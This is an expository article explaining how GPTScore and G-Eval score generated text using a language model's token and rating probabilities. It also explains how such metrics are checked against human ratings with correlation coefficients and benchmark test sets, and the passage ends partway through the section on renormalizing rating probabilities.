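# G-Eval and GPTScore: scoring generated text with a language model's probabilities

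## Scoring generated text and checking the score against human ratings

GPTScore and G-Eval, which both first appeared in early 2023, use a language model to rate machine-written text. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2024) rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, given an instruction that names the desired quality. In G-Eval, Yang Liu and colleagues give a model a rating form and average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Neither method needs a human-written reference answer, and researchers test both by comparing their scores with human ratings of the same texts.

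People who build systems for summarizing, translating or conversing want automatic scores because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, name two difficulties in evaluating generated text. There is no single correct output, and the text has to be judged on several criteria at once. For example, a news summary should pick out the key information, stay faithful to the article and read well, and many different wordings can do all three.

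### Word overlap and references

The traditional approach is to have a person write a reference text that counts as correct, then count the words it shares with the machine's output. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE, from 2004, scores summaries. In its common form, it computes both the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, and reports their harmonic mean, known as F1.

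These counts are quick to compute, but a small change of wording can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing them. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) compare "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". With the first sentence as the reference, the second gets an F1 of 0.93 on single words and 0.77 on word pairs.

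The problem is worse in dialogue, since almost any remark allows many good replies. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) answered every turn with the same string of the ten most common tokens in the dataset, mostly words like "the" and "of". This string scored 25.6 out of 100 on word-overlap F1, 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model.

The references can be poor too. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5. The human-written references averaged 3.26 for coherence, while summaries from BART, a language model of the time, averaged 4.18. Many of the references were bullet points run together, and some contained links to other articles. A metric based on similarity to such references will sometimes give the better summary a lower score.

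These are reasons to use reference-free evaluation, which scores a text without comparing it to a human-written reference. The metric still has access to the source, such as the article or the conversation so far. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) adds that references are expensive, because people must write and check each one and many tasks need several per input. It also notes a drawback of going without them, which is that scoring with a language model's probabilities requires a strong language model, so one text generator grades another.

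### Tokens, log-probabilities and aspects

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For example, if a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and they sum to −2.41, which is the logarithm of 0.09. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. Extra tokens can only lower the sum, so longer texts tend to get lower totals unless researchers divide the sum by the text's length.

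GPTScore and G-Eval both score text with a language model, called the judge model to distinguish it from the system that wrote the text. GPTScore uses the log-probabilities the judge model assigns to the text being evaluated, while G-Eval uses the probabilities it assigns to a few possible ratings.

Both methods score one aspect of quality at a time, such as fluency or factual consistency. Fu and colleagues cover 22 aspects and define each in one line. Their definition of fluency is "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?" Papers often use the same name for an aspect but define it differently. Fu and colleagues define coherence by how much the text makes sense, while the SummEval raters were told that a coherent summary is well organized and builds from sentence to sentence. A correlation for "coherence" may therefore compare a method's scores for one quality with human ratings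 of a slightly different one.

### Correlation with human ratings

Meta-evaluation means testing an automatic metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same texts. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats agreement with human ratings as the most important test of a judge model, on the grounds that such models are meant to replace human annotators. For *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of social reasoning, experts scored 100 responses blind, and the researchers chose GPT-5 as their judge because its scores correlated best with the experts', at 0.76.

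Three coefficients do most of the work. All run from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean no association of the kind measured.

Pearson's r measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of numbers. For human ratings x and metric scores y,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the texts counts. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of texts and asks whether people and metric put the two in the same order. With C pairs in the same order (concordant) and D in opposite orders (discordant), and no ties, τ is (C − D) divided by the number of pairs.

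The table shows invented scores for five summaries, labelled A to E. Metric 1 gives fine-grained scores, and the next column groups those scores into three coarse grades. Metric 2 is a separate metric.

| Text | Human rating | Metric 1 | Metric 1, coarse | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| D | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| E | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 |
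| Pearson's r | | 0.47 | 0.57 | −0.81 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.80 |
| Kendall's τ-b | | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.60 |

Metric 1 illustrates a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings. It gives the worst summary the lowest score, but it puts the best one, E, in the middle, below B, which people rated poorly. It orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, which is better than chance. That might be good enough for comparing averages over many texts, but it would be unreliable for choosing between two particular summaries.

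Metric 2 puts eight of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Negative values like these arise when a metric measures something that good texts have less of. Fabbri and colleagues found a real example when they measured the share of three-word sequences in a summary that do not occur in the article. Across systems, this share had a Kendall correlation of −0.57 with factual consistency, because the systems that copied most from the article also made the fewest factual errors.

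The coefficients can also differ for the same metric. Pearson's r is sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes a noisy metric for which one extra outlier raises Pearson's r to 0.99 while Kendall's τ stays at 0.82. A metric that ranks every text correctly, but whose scores don't rise linearly with the human ratings, gets perfect Spearman and Kendall values and a lower Pearson value.

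Ties complicate matters further, and they are common when people or judge models answer in whole numbers. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the main variants of Kendall's τ differ in what they do about it:

- τ-a divides C − D by the number of all pairs, tied ones included.
- τ-b divides by √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)], where Tₕ counts pairs tied only in the human ratings and Tₘ pairs tied only in the metric's scores.
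- τ-c divides 2(C − D) by n²(k − 1)/k, where n is the number of texts and k the smaller number of distinct values in the two lists. (Deutsch and colleagues print it without the 2, which halves every value.)

For the fine-grained scores of metric 1 all three come to 0.40. The coarse version has six concordant pairs, two discordant and two tied, which gives 0.40 for τ-a, 0.45 for τ-b and 0.48 for τ-c. Pearson and Spearman rise as well. The coarse scores carry less information than the originals, yet most of the figures went up. (Spearman needs some care here too. The textbook shortcut 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in ranks, holds only without ties, and for the coarse scores it gives 0.60 instead of 0.58.)

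None of these variants gives credit for a correct tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two translations, so it gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. A second metric gives six different scores in rising order, so it misses all six tied pairs. The two metrics have nearly equal τ-b values, 0.78 and 0.77, and τ-a is higher for the second. Deutsch and colleagues propose using pairwise accuracy with ties counted, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

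### One correlation per source, or one over everything

Most test sets contain several outputs for each source, for example sixteen summaries of one article. Researchers can compute the correlation between scores and human ratings separately for each source's outputs and average the results, which gives the sample-level correlation. Or they can pool all the outputs and compute it once, which gives the dataset-level correlation. Different papers use different names for these two calculations.

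The sample-level and dataset-level correlations can differ in sign. Suppose people rate three summaries of one article 1, 2 and 3, and three summaries of another article 3, 4 and 5. A metric gives the first three 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other three 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Within each article the order is reversed, so the sample-level Pearson correlation is −1. Over all six summaries the correlation is +0.58, because the metric correctly gives the second article's summaries higher scores overall. If the metric instead gave the first three 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the other three 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the sample-level correlation would be 1 and the dataset-level correlation −0.58. Scores made from token probabilities could plausibly shift between articles like this, since some articles are more predictable than others.

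The choice of calculation can also make a large difference in published results. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports both calculations for the same ChatGPT ratings of dialogue responses. For one aspect, Pearson's r is 0.31 at the dataset level and 0.69 at the sample level. Anyone comparing numbers from two papers has to check which calculation each used.

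Another measure, system-level correlation, averages each system's scores over all sources before correlating them. It tests whether a metric can rank systems, which is easier than ranking single texts. With sixteen systems, the correlation is calculated from sixteen data points.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared twelve combinations of correlation coefficient and grouping on 32 metrics. On SummEval, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient. They also randomly split each dataset's sources in half, ranked the metrics on each half and compared the two rankings. Dataset-level Pearson gave the most stable rankings, with an average agreement of 0.77, against 0.49 for system-level Spearman. Stability is useful, but it does not establish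 that dataset-level Pearson measures the right thing. As the example with two articles shows, this correlation partly reflects how well a metric tells sources apart.

Sample-level correlation is undefined for a source if all its outputs get the same score, from either the human raters or the metric, and in practice that source drops out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues sorted a translation metric's scores into a few buckets, its sample-level correlation rose by a wide margin because the hard sources had dropped out.

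### The test sets and their raters

Four sets of human ratings come up again and again in work on GPTScore and G-Eval.

| Test set | Texts | Raters per text | Scale | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles, 16 summaries each | 3 experts and 5 crowd workers | 1–5 | coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance |
| Topical-Chat | 60 dialogue contexts, 6 responses each | 3 dialogue researchers | 0–1, 1–3 or 1–5, depending on the aspect | understandable, natural, maintains context, interesting, uses knowledge, overall |
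| QAGS | 235 CNN/DailyMail and 239 XSum summaries | 3 crowd workers | yes or no for each sentence | factual consistency |
| FED | 124 conversations, with 3 responses rated in each | 5 crowd workers | mostly no, somewhat, yes; overall 1–5 | 8 for single responses, 10 for whole conversations, plus overall |

In SummEval, consistency means that the summary contains only statements the article supports, fluency concerns individual sentences, and relevance concerns the choice of important content. Papers on metrics usually use 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, though *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) counts 1,700 from 17, and SummEval's own list of average ratings covers 17 systems. Twelve of those 17 averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, so there is very little variation in that aspect for a metric to predict.

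The expert raters for SummEval initially had an agreement of 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then reviewed the ratings on which they differed most, while seeing one another's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. This probably overstates their independent agreement. The crowd workers' agreement was 0.49, but their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', apparently because they gave similar scores for all four aspects. Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert ratings to test metrics.

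The Topical-Chat ratings come from the USR paper. Later work mostly uses four of the six rated aspects, under the names naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. Each context had six responses, four from one dialogue model with different settings and two written by people. The model's responses averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 for overall quality, while the human ones averaged 4.25 and 4.80. A metric could therefore get a respectable correlation just by distinguishing human responses from the model's.

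For QAGS, Wang and colleagues took a majority vote on each sentence and averaged the results over each summary. XSum summaries are single sentences modeled on the opening of a news story, so each can only score 0 or 1, and the XSum half of the set has many ties. A single system generated all the summaries for each news corpus, so each article has only one summary and sample-level correlation can't be computed.

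The same goes for FED, which Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) describe in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*. In its conversations, a person talks with a chatbot (Meena or Mitsuku) or with another person, and each rated response has its own context.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any metric can correlate with their ratings. In Topical-Chat, two people's ratings of naturalness had an average correlation of 0.49. If their errors are independent, a standard formula from psychometrics gives the average of three such raters a reliability of about 0.74. Even a perfect measure of naturalness would then correlate with that average at about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. For QAGS, agreement measured the same way as for SummEval was 0.51 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.34 on XSum. The FED raters appear to agree more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.84 depending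 on the aspect, but Mehri and Eskenazi discarded outlying ratings before computing them.

So a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings is more impressive when the raters agree less with one another. But noise in the human ratings doesn't always explain a low correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings can explain very little of a judge model's disagreement with them.

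## How GPTScore turns token probabilities into a score

GPTScore assumes that, given a suitable instruction, a language model assigns a higher probability to better text. If the instruction is to write a fluent summary of an article, a fluent summary should have a higher log-probability than a garbled one. The judge model only supplies probabilities for text that another system has already written. The assumption is plausible for fluency, since models learn mostly from grammatical text. It is less obvious for factual consistency, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one, and later experiments test it directly.

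### BARTScore, the forerunner

*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) had already scored texts this way. It uses BART, a language model that reads one text and generates another, to compute the probability of the text under evaluation given a second text. Many earlier metrics had used such models only to turn words into numerical features, without using the word-prediction layer, even though the models were trained to predict words.

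The result depends on which text BART reads and which one it has to generate. There are four versions:

- **Source to output:** the probability of a summary given the article. Yuan, Neubig and Liu used this for factuality, coherence and fluency.
- **Reference to output (precision):** the probability of the output given a human-written reference.
- **Output to reference (recall):** the probability of the reference given the output. If a summary leaves out much of the reference's content, the reference becomes harder to predict.
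- **F score:** the average of precision and recall.

So the aspect affects the score only by determining the direction. Coherence, fluency and factuality all use the source-to-output direction, so a summary gets the same score for all three.

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the basic score in two ways. First, they put a short phrase such as "in summary" or "in other words" in front of the text being scored. They collected 70 phrases for scoring from the source and 34 for comparisons with a reference, and for most tasks averaged the scores over the set. For translation they used only "such as", which raised the Kendall correlation on German-to-English from 0.205 to 0.238. Almost all the phrases helped with aspects that concern shared content, but only a few helped with factuality. Second, they trained BART further (fine-tuning), first on news summaries and then on 30,000 paraphrases.

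GPTScore replaces the stock phrase with an instruction that describes the task and the aspect, so the same model can give a summary one score for coherence and another for fluency. Users can also put a few good examples, called demonstrations, before the text. GPTScore does not fine-tune the model. Fu and colleagues argue that training a scoring model for each task and domain costs too much. The cost of computing can't be the whole problem, since BARTScore's paraphrase training took less than an hour on two graphics cards. But for an aspect like "likeable personality", it's hard to see what data one would train on.

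### The formula and a prompt

Fu and colleagues define the score as

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σₜ wₜ · log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S), θ),

where the sum runs over all m tokens of the text. The symbols mean:

- h is the text under evaluation, with tokens h₁ to hₘ.
- d is the task description, and a is the definition of the aspect.
- S is the context, either a source or a reference.
- T is a template that arranges d, a and S into a prompt.
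- θ stands for the parameters of the judge model.
- wₜ is the weight of the token at position t.

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the log-probability of the whole text after the prompt.

Take the fluency of a summary. Fu and colleagues turn their one-line definition of fluency into adjectives by hand and add them to a summarization prompt from OpenAI's published examples. The prompt then starts "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text:", and after that come the article, the marker "Tl;dr" and the summary. "Tl;dr" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and what follows it is usually a summary. The calculation then goes like this:

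1. Put the article and the summary under evaluation into the prompt.
2. Run the judge model once over the whole string, and at each position look up the probability of the token that actually comes next.
3. Keep these probabilities for the summary's tokens only, and ignore those for the instruction, the article and "Tl;dr".
4. Take the logarithms, multiply each by its weight and add them up.

If the summary starts "The council will close the bridge", the first value is the probability of "The" after "Tl;dr", the second is the probability of "council" after "Tl;dr The", and so on. The instruction and the article come before all these tokens, so they can affect every value. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of what facts language models know, uses the same single-pass calculation to score correct answers that a model never produced.

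The coherence prompt has the word "coherent" where the fluency prompt has "fluent and grammatical", and the consistency prompt has "factually consistent". The article and the summary stay the same, so any difference between a summary's coherence and fluency scores comes from those few words. Some of the prompts are very similar. For example, the factuality prompt has "a summary with consistent facts", and the relevance prompt has "a relevant summary with consistent details".

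Fu and colleagues also ran a "vanilla" version with no instruction, in which the prompt is just the article, "Tl;dr" and the summary. A summary scored from its article then gets the same score for every aspect, as it does in BARTScore.

Demonstrations are good examples placed before the actual case, in the same pattern of article, "Tl;dr" and summary. Fu and colleagues used them for translation, where they tried up to twelve examples, and for data-to-text, where a system turns structured information, such as a restaurant's details, into a sentence. Someone has to decide which examples are good, so this version needs a small amount of human labeling but no training.

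### Sum or mean

The weights wₜ look like a technicality, but they can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented texts:

| | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.25 | −3.22 | −0.80 |
| Text B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | −3.46 | −0.58 |

Text B has the higher mean because its tokens are more probable on average, but text A has the higher sum because B has six tokens and each one lowers its total. Setting every weight to 1 gives the sum, and setting every weight to 1/m gives the mean. Fu and colleagues write only that they "treat each token equally", which is true of both weightings.

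Summing log-probabilities favors shorter texts. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), choosing among answers this way may often select the shortest. This would be a serious flaw when comparing summaries of different lengths, because a three-word summary could score higher than a good paragraph.

Padding can improve the mean, because any token that is more predictable than the text's average raises it. Adding a fifth token with probability 0.9 to text A lowers the sum to −3.32 but raises the mean to −0.66. The mean also has a weaker justification, since only the sum corresponds to the probability of the whole string. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), which used both to choose among category labels, treats the mean, or length-normalized score, as a widely used heuristic.

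GPTScore most likely uses the mean of the token log-probabilities. BARTScore has the same formula and nearly the same sentence about equal weights, and Pengfei Liu is an author of both papers. BARTScore's released code, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, so "equal weights" there means a weight of 1/m for each token. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) also writes BARTScore as an average. The documentation for Fu and colleagues' code is less helpful, because its commands have switches for instructions and demonstrations but none for length.

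Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) provide some indirect evidence in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*. They ran 20 probability-based evaluators, including six GPTScore variants, on news summaries. Several GPTScore variants gave high scores to BART's summaries, and a closer look showed that certain evaluators preferred longer summaries. That preference would be more surprising with a sum than with a mean. Still, anyone who reimplements GPTScore from the formula alone could reasonably choose the sum and get different rankings.

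The weights can also be unequal. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, giving rare words more weight, and weighting tokens by their prior probability. None of these did better than equal weights.

Even the mean depends on how a model splits text into tokens. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* notes that two models can give every string the same probability and still have different means per token. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of bytes instead avoids this. The difference in tokenization matters less when a single judge model ranks all the texts, but it is a reason not to compare raw scores from different models. The scores also have no natural scale, so a score of −0.58 doesn't correspond to any particular grade.

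GPTScore does not correct for how likely the text would be without its source. *Lessons from the Trenches* describes doing this by subtracting the text's log-probability without the source from its log-probability with the source. The difference is how much the source raised the text's log-probability. Without this correction, a summary in common, predictable wording has an advantage whatever the article is about.

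### Scoring against a reference

For summaries, GPTScore normally uses the probability of the summary given the article, so it doesn't need a human-written reference. For data-to-text and translation, Fu and colleagues use the probability of the output given such a reference. They do this because they wanted to evaluate English text, but the source in data-to-text isn't ordinary prose and the source in their translation test is Chinese.

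| Task | Tokens scored | What comes before them |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | the summary | an instruction and the article |
| Data-to-text | the generated description | an instruction and a reference description |
| Translation | the English translation | an instruction and an English reference |
| Dialogue | probably the answer "Yes" | a question about quality and the conversation |

For data-to-text and translation, GPTScore's prompts present the output as a paraphrase of a reference. The prompt for translation fluency gives an instruction to rewrite a text "to make it more grammatical and well-written", followed by the reference, the phrase "In other words," and the translation. A translation therefore gets a high score if it is a probable rewording of the reference. Using references brings back the expense of writing them and the risk that they are poor. Unlike BLEU, though, GPTScore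 can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

The direction of scoring is easy to get wrong. In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, Fu and colleagues wrote that they scored data-to-text and translation from the source, but the adjacent text gave reasons for not doing so. The 2024 version says they used the reference instead. Its appendix marks these prompts with a two-way arrow, meaning that the reference and the output can be swapped, as in BARTScore's recall. The appendix also has reference-based prompts for every summarization aspect, so the label "GPTScore on summaries" doesn't specify whether a reference was used.

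### Dialogue as a yes-or-no question

The dialogue prompts instead instruct the model to answer a question about a conversation between a human and an AI. For interest, the question is "Are the responses of AI interesting? (a) Yes. (b) No." The conversation comes next, and the prompt ends with "Answer: Yes."

Fu and colleagues don't state which of these tokens they score. They probably score the answer itself, so the score is the log-probability of "Yes", perhaps with the full stop, given the question and the conversation before it. Their general formula suggests scoring the tokens of the chatbot's response instead, but then the words "Answer: Yes." at the end would have no effect. This is because they ran the dialogue tests only with GPT-3 models, which process text from left to right, so the probability of a token depends only on what comes before it.

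The dialogue version is therefore effectively a different method. In summarization, GPTScore uses the probabilities the judge model assigns to the text itself, leaving the quality judgment implicit, while in dialogue it uses the probabilities of a verdict on the text, much as G-Eval does. The length of the response no longer enters the calculation directly, and a response in unusual wording doesn't lose points just for being improbable.

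A weakness of using only the probability of "Yes" is that the score ignores the probability of "No". Suppose the judge model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3 for one conversation, and 0.5 and 0.1 for another, with the rest going to other ways of starting an answer. The first conversation scores higher on the probability of "Yes", but the second scores higher on the ratio of "Yes" to "No", which is 5 compared with 2 for the first. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which studies how AI agents choose actions, uses the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is equivalent to using the ratio.

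The question about specificity is also oddly worded. The judge model is asked whether the responses are "generic or specific to the conversation", and can answer only "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" doesn't clearly mean "specific", so it's uncertain what the resulting score measures.

### Aspects, tasks and models

Fu and colleagues designed GPTScore to measure any quality that a user can describe in words, without new training for each one. They tested it on 22 aspects across four tasks, ranging from grammar to whether a chatbot is inquisitive or can recover from its mistakes. Their list of definitions covers only 21 aspects. The missing one is probably naturalness, which has a data-to-text prompt but no definition.

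GPTScore reports 37 datasets, although an appendix gives the number as nine. The larger figure matches the number of dataset-and-aspect pairs, so SummEval counts four times, once for each of its aspects. Of the 37 pairs, 18 are in dialogue, 10 in summarization, six in data-to-text and three in translation. Scoring a text by its probability given the source, the version people usually have in mind, therefore accounts for at most 10 of the 37.

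The 19 judge models come from four groups:

| Group | Number of models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5 | 350 million to 175 billion |
| OPT | 5 | 350 million to 66 billion |
| Flan-T5 | 5 | 80 million to 11 billion |
| GPT-2 and GPT-J | 4 | 355 million to 6 billion |

Two of the GPT-3 models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, have 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had tuned the second on human feedback. Fu and colleagues list the omission of ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models as a limitation. All 19 models they tested are older than those, or at least older than the versions they had in mind. Researchers could download the OPT, Flan-T5, GPT-2 and GPT-J models, but could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API.

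### Getting probabilities for text the model did not write

To compute GPTScore for a summary written by another system, a user needs the judge model's probability for each token in the summary. Many model interfaces don't provide these probabilities. An interface may return log-probabilities for the tokens its model generates but not for tokens the user supplies.

OpenAI's early GPT-3 interface had an "echo" option that returned the prompt along with the model's continuation, and log-probabilities could cover both. A forum post, *I'm seeing a difference in the log probabilities for the same tokens*, includes a response from January 2022 for the prompt "Hello, my name is". The model's log-probability for "is", which the user had typed, was −0.06, a probability of about 0.94.

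GPTScore needs token probabilities, which the newer gpt-3.5-turbo did not return when *Chainpoll* (2023) compared GPTScore with its own method of detecting false statements. *Chainpoll* instead ran GPTScore with the older text-curie-001, which in internal tests had done as well as or better than most OpenAI models on probability-based methods.

The old type of interface still exists, but OpenAI's reference page for it, *Create completion*, lists only three models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. The list includes none of the five GPT-3 models in the GPTScore paper, so the dialogue tests can't be rerun there as published. The documentation still includes the echo option and log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely output tokens at each position, but not log-probabilities for the echoed prompt.

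Other providers differ in whether they return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports the results of sending a one-token request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. This figure overstates how many could support GPTScore, because the request was for the probabilities of a generated token, and GPTScore needs those of supplied text. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity* (2026) also found closed interfaces that returned probabilities for generated tokens but not for supplied text, and others that returned none.

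The dependable way to get token probabilities is to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related method. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a page in the documentation for the institute's Inspect evaluation software, describes a ready-made scorer that uses only the last part of a string and treats the rest as context, as GPTScore requires. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so lower is better. It is 2.24 for text A in the example above and 1.78 for text B. The scorer works with vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, and with Amazon's SageMaker service if that service runs vLLM.

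Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, but the GPTScore prompts don't address these markers. UK AISI recommends sending raw text without them for its perplexity scorers, because they would distort the probabilities. *Inside-Out* included the markers when scoring answers to questions, exactly as if the model had generated the answer. Either choice is defensible, but the two will give different scores for the same summary, so researchers who report a GPTScore result from a chat model should say which one they used.

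As a fallback for closed models, *Extending Minimal Pairs* suggests sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears. This can work for short answers but not for whole summaries. A 60-token summary with a mean log-probability of −0.58 has a total probability of less than one in a quadrillion, so no realistic number of samples would contain it.

The dialogue version of GPTScore is much easier to run on closed models. If the score is the probability of "Yes", the judge model can generate the answer itself, and the user only needs "Yes" to appear among the most likely first tokens. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity* used this kind of workaround with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With two of its three prompt wordings, both "yes" and "no" always appeared among those tokens. With the third, at least one was missing in five of GPT-4o-mini's cases, which the researchers had to leave out.

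## How G-Eval turns criteria and a form into a score

Like GPTScore's dialogue prompts, G-Eval uses the probabilities of a verdict on the text, but the verdict is usually a number on a rating scale instead of "Yes", and the prompt is much longer. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes three components: a prompt that defines the task and the aspect, a list of evaluation steps that a language model writes, and a function that turns the rating probabilities into a score.

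### The coherence prompt

For the coherence of a SummEval summary, the scoring prompt has five parts, in this order:

1. The task introduction explains that the model will get one summary of a news article and has to "rate the summary on one metric".
2. The aspect definition, under the heading "Evaluation Criteria", gives coherence a scale of 1 to 5 and defines it essentially as SummEval did for its human raters. A summary should not be "just a heap of related information".
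3. The evaluation steps are to read the article and find its main topic and key points, to check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and to assign a score from 1 to 5.
4. The article and the summary follow in full.
5. The form consists of the line "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY):" and, below it, "- Coherence:" with nothing after the colon.

The prompt ends with an empty field, so the model should generate a rating next. Liu and colleagues call this form-filling. The prompt also includes the words "scores ONLY", so the model should return a number without any explanation, which is called score-only output.

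G-Eval uses the raters' definition, which avoids the mismatch in GPTScore's coherence scores. Each aspect needs its own prompt, so scoring 1,600 summaries on four aspects takes 6,400 prompts.

### Evaluation steps written by a model

People write parts 1 and 2, but a model writes the steps in part 3. Liu and colleagues give it the task introduction and the definition of coherence, add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let it continue. This prompt contains no article or summary. They then paste the same steps into the scoring prompt for every text.

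They call this auto chain-of-thought, or auto-CoT, which is a slightly misleading name. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning about a particular problem before answering it. Auto-CoT is a fixed list of instructions, much like the guidelines that human raters get, and the model rates each summary without writing any reasoning about it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps can also help explain the results, but it's hard to see how, because a list that is identical for every summary can't explain why one got a 2 and another a 4.

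The generated steps can also change what the model is rating. The definition of coherence concerns only structure, but in the second step the model also checks whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval treats as part of relevance. A well-organized summary of a minor detail should score well under the definition but badly on that step.

Mistakes in the steps matter because the steps go into every prompt. In the May 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues, the third step in a diagram gives a scale of 1 to 10 but names 5 as the top score. The preprint's appendix has 1 to 5, and the version published that December corrects the diagram. When using auto-CoT, it is worth reading the steps before scoring thousands of texts with them.

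### From rating probabilities to a score

Liu and colleagues found two problems with simply using the digit the model returns as the score. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores vary little and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also usually answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties.

Their remedy is to use the probabilities of all the ratings. If the ratings on the scale are s₁ to sₙ, and the model gives rating sᵢ the probability p(sᵢ), then

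score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ.

This is the probability-weighted score. Here it is for two invented summaries:

| Rating | Probability, summary F | Probability, summary G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Likeliest rating | 3 | 3 |
| Probability-weighted score | 2.59 | 3.24 |

For summary F, the sum is 0.10 + 0.74 + 1.14 + 0.56 + 0.05 = 2.59. Taking the most likely digit would give both summaries a 3, but the weighted score reflects that the probabilities lean toward 2 for the first and toward 4 for the second.

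The two faults are the same problem, which is that rounding discards the differences between texts that get the same digit. Low variance alone doesn't lower a correlation, because Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ all stay the same if every score shrinks toward 3 in proportion. Weighted scores can still bunch around 3, but they put the texts in some order.

We can only tell whether that order is any good by testing it. The formula also treats the ratings as evenly spaced, so going from 1 to 2 counts as the same improvement as going from 4 to 5. It discards the shape of the distribution, so a summary with half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gets a 3, the same as a summary with all its probability on 3.

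### Probability on tokens that are not ratings

The formula works as intended only if the probabilities of the ratings add up to 1, but a model may also give some probability to other tokens, such as a line break or the first word of an explanation. Suppose 8% of the probability for summary F goes to such tokens and the ratings share the other 92% in the same proportions as before. The sum is then 0.92 × 2.59 = 2.38, so the format of the model's answer lowers the score by 0.21 points even though the summary is just as coherent.

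The fix is to renormalize, which means dividing by the total probability of the valid ratings:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ / Σᵢ p(sᵢ).

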